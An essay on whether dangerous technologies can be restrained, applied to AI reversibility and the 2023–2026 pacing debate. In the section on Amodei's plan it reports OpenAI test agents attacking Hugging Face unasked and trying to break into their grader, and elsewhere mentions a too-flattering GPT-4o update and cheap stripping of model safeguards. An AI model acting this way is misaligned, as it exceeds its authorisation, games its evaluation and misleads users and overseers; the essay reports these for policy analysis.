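AI Impacts considers the main weakness of its evidence to be that those who could have pursued a technology may not have stood to gain much from it themselves. Society would have benefited enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them a month sooner, so the delay may not show that the company resisted a strong incentive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other plausible cases, including CFCs and GM crops, but the group has not investigated them.

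In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, argues that people have often delayed or abandoned technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Maas has also compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study.

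The causes vary widely. Investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, while the United States dropped some exotic nuclear weapons partly because of treaties. The sawmill case is weak evidence about whether governments can agree to stop something they want. Maas's essay also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, though historians dispute this account. It attributes the decline of early electric cars to an image of petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries explain the decline at least as well.

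Heninger also argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it from spreading. Inventing something usually takes skilled people, capital and a good chance of profit, and countries that defy international norms seldom have all of these. Copying is easier because the design already exists and people know it works. Nuclear weapons partly fit this argument, since the Soviet Union built its first bomb with the help of stolen American plans. But most countries still don't have nuclear weapons, so people can sometimes limit the spread of an invention if it needs rare materials.

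### The cases nobody remembers

Lists like these cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers looked for cases in which it did. To measure that, they would need to list every dangerous and tempting technology, then count those that people held back from. Such a list would be very hard to make, because abandoned projects leave few records and governments may keep them secret. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how common restraint is, since the weapons that armies built are much better known than the ones they rejected.

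Suppose people restrained 40 of 100 tempting technologies and pursued the other 60. If historians know about 90% of the pursued technologies but only 25% of the restrained ones, they will count 54 pursued and 10 restrained. Restraint will seem to have succeeded in 16% of cases instead of 40%.

Historians can also make the opposite mistake, crediting restraint when the abandoned technology would never have worked or was not worth having. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, far larger than any military target required, and the nuclear-powered aircraft was heavy, expensive and dangerous to its crew. If historians add 30 such failures to the 10 genuine cases, restraint will seem to have succeeded in 43% of cases. The two mistakes nearly cancel out in this example, but no one knows how large either is in reality.

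This matters less for the claim of inevitability, because the phase-out of CFCs is enough to disprove the rule that people never give up a valuable technology. The lists are much less useful for estimating how likely a particular attempt is to succeed.

### Whether recognising the danger is the hard part

On 18 September 2026, the *New York Times* drew hope from the control of nuclear weapons in an editorial titled "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again." Nine days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that many people who build advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade.

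In reply to the editorial, Mudd explains why such a danger is hard to recognise, using an idea from Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Anders thought that people had become able to make things whose effects they couldn't imagine, and called this the "Promethean gap". People can picture one dead child much more easily than a million. There are photographs of ruined cities but none of human extinction, so people may accept that AI could cause it without feeling any urgency.

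Some of the record supports Mudd. Eleven years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years after the discovery. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Vivid events can also mislead people about the size of a danger. Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants, although coal smoke had killed far more Germans than nuclear accidents.

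Other cases suggest that recognizing a danger is not always the main obstacle to restraining a technology. The biologists of 1974 paused experiments over an entirely hypothetical danger. The Soviet government wanted biological weapons partly because it understood what they could do. The destruction of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain in 1945, but an American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed the next year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades later, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two largest nuclear powers close to war.

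The editorial is right that societies can restrain a dangerous technology, but the history of nuclear weapons supports a more limited hope than the editorial's title suggests. Governments limited how many countries had the bomb and, so far, its use, but they didn't stop its development or get rid of it. Even those limits took much more than recognizing that the bomb was dangerous.

### How AI compares

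| Technology | Stage when restraint began | Value given up | Can outsiders check? | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | First experiments | Months of research | Partly, through funders | Safer experiments |
| Human cloning | Before first use | Small so far | Partly | Fertility treatment |
| Gene-edited babies | Before first use | Small so far | Poorly | Choosing among embryos |
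| American supersonic airliner | Prototype | Probably small | Yes | Ordinary jets |
| Blinding lasers | First weapons | Small | Poorly | Other weapons |
| GM crops in Europe | First harvests | Moderate | Yes | Other crops |
| CFCs | Wide use | Small, once substitutes existed | Yes, by measuring the air | Other chemicals |
| German nuclear power | Wide use | Billions of euros a year | Yes | Coal, gas, wind and solar |
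| Nuclear weapons | After use in war | Large for some countries | Mostly | Protection by an ally |
| Biological weapons | Existing stocks | Small for nuclear powers | Poorly | Other weapons |
| Very capable AI | Wide use, while still improving | Probably very large | Large data centres, partly | Weaker AI and human work |

In most cases where restraint has lasted, people gave up little or had a good substitute. AI is more like nuclear weapons, as Mechanize argues, in that it is valuable and has no close substitute. But most countries have gone without nuclear weapons for decades, so such a technology need not spread to everyone who could use it.

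Like nuclear weapons, AI also needs large, expensive facilities, at least for training the most capable models. Inspectors can find a big data centre, but its purpose is harder to establish. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station is recognisable early in its construction. A trained model, unlike enriched uranium, can also be copied as a file.

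Maas's essay lists features that made past technologies easier to abandon, such as a long and uncertain route to any benefit, no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution and public aversion. It finds these absent or weaker in AI. AI still lacks the first two, because companies now earn money from each generation of models. It differs less from the abandoned technologies in public opinion than it once did, because most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

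Dobie (2026) remarks in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* that people who create a threat rarely ask others to stop them, but the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft did so in early December 2026. Berg and his colleagues did something similar in 1974, but they postponed their own experiments without waiting for a law. They also had less to lose, since none of them ran a company that rivals could overtake during the pause.

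The greatest difference may be how much failure people can tolerate. Chinese factories broke the ban on CFC-11, but the ozone layer is still expected to recover. AI Impacts warns that a single superintelligent system might endanger everyone. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of breaking a ban in any year, there would be only a 37% chance that all ten would comply for ten years. That would be a good record for a treaty on lasers or crops, where one violation does limited harm, but a poor one if the first violation could kill everyone. Even then, a ban that failed after ten years would have given researchers ten more years to make such a system safe.

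## What has proved reversible in AI so far

Companies and governments have withdrawn parts of AI several times, and some of these withdrawals lasted only days. A chatbot in daily use depends on chips and the software written for them, a method for building models, a trained model, permission to operate, and people who have arranged their work around it. Some of these are far easier to undo than others.

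### Chips and methods

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. The basic training method was decades old, but graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, which happened to be what neural networks needed. Hooker (2020) named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can look like failures until suitable machines exist. Hooker added that trying anything new becomes more expensive as chips become more specialised.

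The transformer may be a winner of this kind. During training it processes all the words of a passage in parallel, which suits graphics chips, while the recurrent networks it displaced processed them one at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if designers keep optimising chips for transformers, researchers may neglect text diffusion, a method that drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it. Text diffusion might prove better in the long run, but the transformer's head start makes a fair comparison difficult, as happened with nuclear reactors.

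Researchers can still change which methods dominate AI, as they did when transformers replaced recurrent networks within a few years. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they can also influence hardware, for instance by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a market. But replacing the transformer would only substitute one way of building capable AI for another, and the transformer design, which Google published in 2017, would remain public.

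Most developers use chips from the American company Nvidia and program them with its CUDA software. Every program written for CUDA makes Nvidia's chips more useful, so the chips have increasing returns, as in Arthur's model. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that for years developers tuned the programs that run AI models to CUDA, and that adapting them to the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei was slow and difficult. American export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to try anyway.

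At the start of December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newest chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that this system already handles substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, users' requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, adds that 97.2% of the input was already in a cache, a store of earlier results, so the chips had to process an average of only about 2,800 new tokens per request.

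DeepSeek has therefore shown that a very skilled company can run a finished model at scale without Nvidia, although the figures are its own and come from one service. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute, told the newspaper that DeepSeek had not released every component of a full service. He also said that running a model is easier to adapt to a particular chip than training one, because the model no longer changes.

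DeepSeek's code works on Nvidia's chips too, which makes it easier to switch chip suppliers but may make AI as a whole harder to stop. Zhong expects that moving more everyday work to Chinese chips would free other high-end chips for training the next frontier models. Governments would also have less power to restrain AI by controlling the sale of one company's chips.

### Models that anyone can copy

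A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet. Others release open weights, which anyone can copy and run. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it can't recall open weights, because it doesn't know who has copies and has no access to their computers.

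Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who each chair a US House committee, investigated how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In their report, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Garbarino and Moolenaar think that models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt and rename it, and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

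Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Spending records are little help in tracing such models. Airbnb, for example, uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and had paid their developers nothing.

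*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models once they have become established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The delivery company DoorDash gave the investigators a much lower estimate for its own systems. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It expected that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but thought it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

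DoorDash had an interest in sounding untroubled, and it knows which models it runs, which many companies may not. But its estimate is for real systems, while the chairmen's prediction rests on an analogy with equipment that engineers had to remove from towers by hand. For many companies, finding the models may take longer than replacing them, so the chairmen's proposal for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, is sensible.

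A developer can't take back an open-weight model once it is released, even if every American company stops using it. The chairmen cite a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu is better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model. They add that people can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu can still keep its next model private.

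Old open-weight models become less important as better ones appear. A company that uses one for customer service will probably stop within a few years without being asked. Misuse may last longer, since an attacker needs only a model good enough to break into a neglected system.

### A model that its owner withdrew twice

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o at any time because it hosts the model, which it introduced in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested, and five days later Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

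*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as having built it into their work. One person in a creative business called the model's sudden loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on one website, so they can't show how common these feelings were. But a fairly small group of customers did have some influence, because OpenAI later said it brought the model back after hearing from a subset of paying users who needed more time to change over.

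OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for six more months. In January 2026 it announced that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026), and on 13 February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time without reversing the decision. The percentage somewhat understates users' attachment, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o by then. Even 0.1% was also a large number of people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some of them tried to build their own versions.

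*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts from the whole dispute and concluded that a technically newer model isn't necessarily an effective replacement for long-time users of the old one. It also mentions an earlier reversal, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

Businesses that use GPT-4o through their own software have kept it for longer. OpenAI plans to end standard access to the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that. Users can't restore the model themselves, but OpenAI can as long as it keeps the weights.

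### Services that regulators stopped

Governments can stop a hosted service quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. The Garante objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models.

Two weeks later, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had to explain how it processed data, let people correct or erase false information about themselves, and ask users their age. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes that included new rights to opt out, according to the German broadcaster DW. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its models without the data it had already used, so the ban changed the service but left the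 trained models as they were.

The Garante got OpenAI to change its service within a month, and in 2024 it also fined the company €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the service changed. PPC Land explains that the court decided Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, without finding the company innocent.

In a more recent example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into construction zones. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway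 rides in 2026. The company had resumed them after the first. Its cars kept running on city streets, and most passengers lost only some time.

Each regulator dealt with a single company that controlled its service centrally and wanted to stay in the market. They restricted these services after problems people could see and describe, such as a taxi among roadworks. The Garante could not have restricted a model this way if thousands of Italians had already downloaded it.

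### What people lose when AI is taken away

Italy's ban also let economists measure dependence on AI. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, in Italy, France and Portugal. They compared the eight weeks before the ban with the four weeks during it and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT cut the Italians' coding output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When it returned, their reviews and discussions of one another's work increased by 9.6%.

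*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers only the first four working days of the ban. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced programmers did more and better work than before. The paper replaced an early version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which used a much smaller sample and reported that output fell by about half over two days.

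The two studies disagree about beginners, who lost the most output according to Bonabi and colleagues. Both can be right, because a beginner may save time at first by not having to find ChatGPT's mistakes, and then miss its help over a longer project. Neither study found that programmers as a group were close to helpless without it. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and a rival coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, remained available. Some people also seem to have got round the ban with software that hides their location. Withdrawing every coding assistant today would presumably cause a far larger loss than the 6.4% measured in 2023, because programmers now leave much more of their work to AI.

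People may get less done without a tool because the tool was useful, not because they have lost any skill. To detect lost skills, researchers must compare people who lose access to AI with people who never had it, or with their own performance before they used it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues made the first kind of comparison with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody had AI. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

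Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues made the second comparison in Polish hospitals, where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Other things may also have changed, such as the mix of patients, so this is weaker evidence than the Turkish experiment. Neither study followed people long enough to show how quickly the skill returns with practice.

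Enrolment on American computer science courses fell in autumn 2026. If students are staying away because they expect AI to do the programming, the country could later have too few people able to work without AI, though that shortage is only a forecast so far. Past falls have reversed, but slowly. American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004 and 38,000 in 2009, after the dot-com crash had made the subject less attractive. The number returned to its 2004 level only around 2015, then passed 100,000 a few years later. Students came back because there were well-paid jobs to train for, and AI might take away that incentive.

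### Money already spent

In August 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). In autumn 2026, shares in AI companies fell sharply. A fall like that can make it harder to pay for new data centres, but it gives owners little reason to close the ones they have.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and earns $1.5 billion a year. Repaying the construction cost would take 20 years, much longer than the chips last, so nobody would build another. But the owner still does better running it than closing it, as long as it earns more than $1 billion a year. If the owner goes bankrupt and a buyer gets the data centre for $2 billion, the buyer recovers that money in four years and can afford to sell computing cheaply. Similarly, after the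 dot-com crash, the new owners of bankrupt companies' fibre-optic cables got capacity cheaply. A financial crash could therefore slow the growth of AI and still leave more people using it.

Investment in data centres is easier to reverse in one respect, because their chips become outdated within several years, whereas a railway tunnel can last for a century. If investors stopped paying for replacements, much of the computing power would gradually lose its value without anyone ordering a shutdown. Hughes's idea of technological momentum suggests that owners would first ask governments for help, as IG Farben did with its petrol made from coal. Nobody has yet been able to test whether governments would find AI companies too important to refuse.

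The table orders the layers from easiest to hardest to reverse. The order in the middle is uncertain, because nobody has yet tried to replace transformers or close data centres on a large scale.

| What people would have to undo | Who could do it | Likely cost or delay | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed or hosted service | Regulators or the company | Days to stop it, weeks or more to fix it | ChatGPT left Italy for four weeks; Waymo halted freeway rides twice in 2026 |
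| A hosted model | Its owner | Days, plus users' anger | OpenAI restored GPT-4o in five days, then retired it from ChatGPT |
| A company's use of one model | That company | From almost nothing to about six months | DoorDash's estimate, not yet tested |
| Reliance on one chip supplier | Skilled developers | A large engineering effort | DeepSeek runs a model on Huawei chips; training is harder to move |
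| The dominant method | Researchers and chip makers | Probably years | Transformers replaced recurrent networks |
| Data centres | Owners and investors | Large losses, or several years without new chips | Shares fell, but existing centres still have reason to run |
| Lost skills | Schools, employers and workers | Unknown for individuals, perhaps a decade for a profession | Some measured losses; recovery not yet measured |
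| Open weights | Nobody, once copies have spread | No known method | Companies can stop using a model but can't recall it |

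## Attempts to slow AI, from the 2023 letter to December 2026

All of these reversals concerned existing AI. Attempts to slow the development of stronger models test more directly whether people can change AI's course. The first large attempt was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, released eight days earlier. Its signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories refused.

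No major developer announced a pause. In May Google released its model PaLM 2 and said it was training the next one, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company. Altman told a Senate committee in May that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. That was close to what the signatories wanted, but the letter probably wasn't the reason, since Altman had already criticised it.

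AI advanced faster after the 2023 letter. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of what models can do. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on this index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, about a year after the letter. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The letter didn't lead to a lasting slowdown, though nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without it.

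Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. He says the models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but he also argues that slowing down now would give the public time to deliberate, and a pause in 2023 could have done that too.

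In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Google released Gemini 3 Pro less than four weeks after the statement came out. The release would not have breached the proposed ban, because Gemini 3 Pro is not a superintelligence, but it illustrates a difficulty with such a ban, since developers can keep improving their models for years without agreeing on which step would break it.

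### The employees' statement and a resignation

Employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in July 2026. Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve without stopping their development.

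The signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time", which would be valuable even if nobody used it, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In some versions of the race between developers, that knowledge is enough to make restraint worthwhile. IFP, an American policy institute, counts over 1,300 signatories and recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

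On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

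Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Senior employees rarely say this about their employer, and it makes it harder to believe that companies invented the danger to sell products. However, this is one researcher's judgement, and he stayed at Anthropic.

### Amodei's plan

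Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days after Coxon resigned. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but he now wants one for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it does a growing share of the work of building its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident in July, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

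His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult, so this step needs help from governments.
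3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

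Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead over China and wants to keep the export controls on chips. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a delay that long would use up the whole lead. The plan can gain the extra time and preserve the lead only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because it can't get enough chips.

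Amodei (2026) explained the speed limit in more detail on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes that Congress require a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company finishes a much stronger model every 90 days, and its research goes twice as fast with the newest model as with the one before. With a 14-day wait, it would lose about 8% of the research it could have done in those 90 days. It would lose a third with a 60-day wait and half with a 90-day wait. The rule would also need a good definition of "significantly more capable", because otherwise a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait.

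Pacing lies between the two poles of the public argument. Amodei treats AI's arrival as inevitable and calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", but he thinks people can choose its pace. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build it and how fast.

### Support and opposition

Musk, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He added that companies didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety.

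Others suspected self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that suited it. The rules Amodei now proposes answer part of the charge, because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would spare most start-ups. But a speed limit could still protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

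In September that company was Anthropic, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, because he thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes what is profitable. Amodei also asks for laws, so the two disagree less about regulation than about how far to trust the companies until it exists.

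Trump opposed the plan that week in posts on his social network, and Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed the plan. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means, on which abilities and for how long. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

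The government's actions were less hostile than the president's posts. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged other companies to take steps similar to Amodei's, and Altman says the laboratories agreed under it to establish safety standards. The accord is much weaker than a law, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the subject as a hoax.

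Some critics want AI development to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first thought Amodei was proposing slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer, and he believes the driver should stop. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new data centres in December 2025. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but developers could keep improving their methods on existing computers.

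Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses numbers to argue the opposite. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic leads and only 60% when someone else does, Anthropic makes things worse by dropping out. This assumes that dropping out wouldn't change the 60%. Advocates of a unilateral stop expect it to alarm the public and governments. If that raised the chance of a good outcome above 80%, stopping would be the better choice, though nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers.

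### What companies have done since September

Calls for a slowdown cost companies little. A commitment can cost more, but it may still leave the pace of AI unchanged. By early December, the main proposals had got this far:

| Step | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | In place | Six METR staff received employee-like access in October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Begun | OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November |
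| Later start for Anthropic's next model | Under way | Delayed from November until at least January |
| Pause in Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | In force | Lasts until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic staff moved to safety and security | Under way | Dozens have moved and over 100 more are moving |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic only |
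| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed | No law yet |
| Common limits on pretraining | Proposed | OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to measure them |

Embedded evaluators don't slow AI by themselves, but Amodei wants them because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down unless an outsider can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early idea of how well this works. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, so the facts the public needs to judge the pace of AI could also increase it.

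Anthropic's delay in training its latest model is the clearest case of a company holding back. The company put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic separately paused general releases, as Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause keeps new models from most customers but doesn't prevent Anthropic from using them in its own research.

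Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, so the delay isn't trivial. However, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't tell, though the embedded evaluators might be able to. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is more convincing because it is expensive and hard to explain as part of a normal cycle.

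Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little, or that a safer company is worth more. Either way, the rise weakens the claim that financial markets make any restraint impossible, though it doesn't show how investors would react to a year-long delay.

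Other companies kept going. OpenAI postponed its own share sale while it worked on safety, but it moved from GPT-6 in September to GPT-6.2 by the end of November and had a stronger model in-house. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also still racing. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the leader's safety practices, but he admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he sees little to gain from others copying them.

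### Measuring the pace

To limit the pace of AI, companies first have to agree on how to measure it. In November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens it hasn't seen before. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss, and better models score lower on both measures. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

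Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

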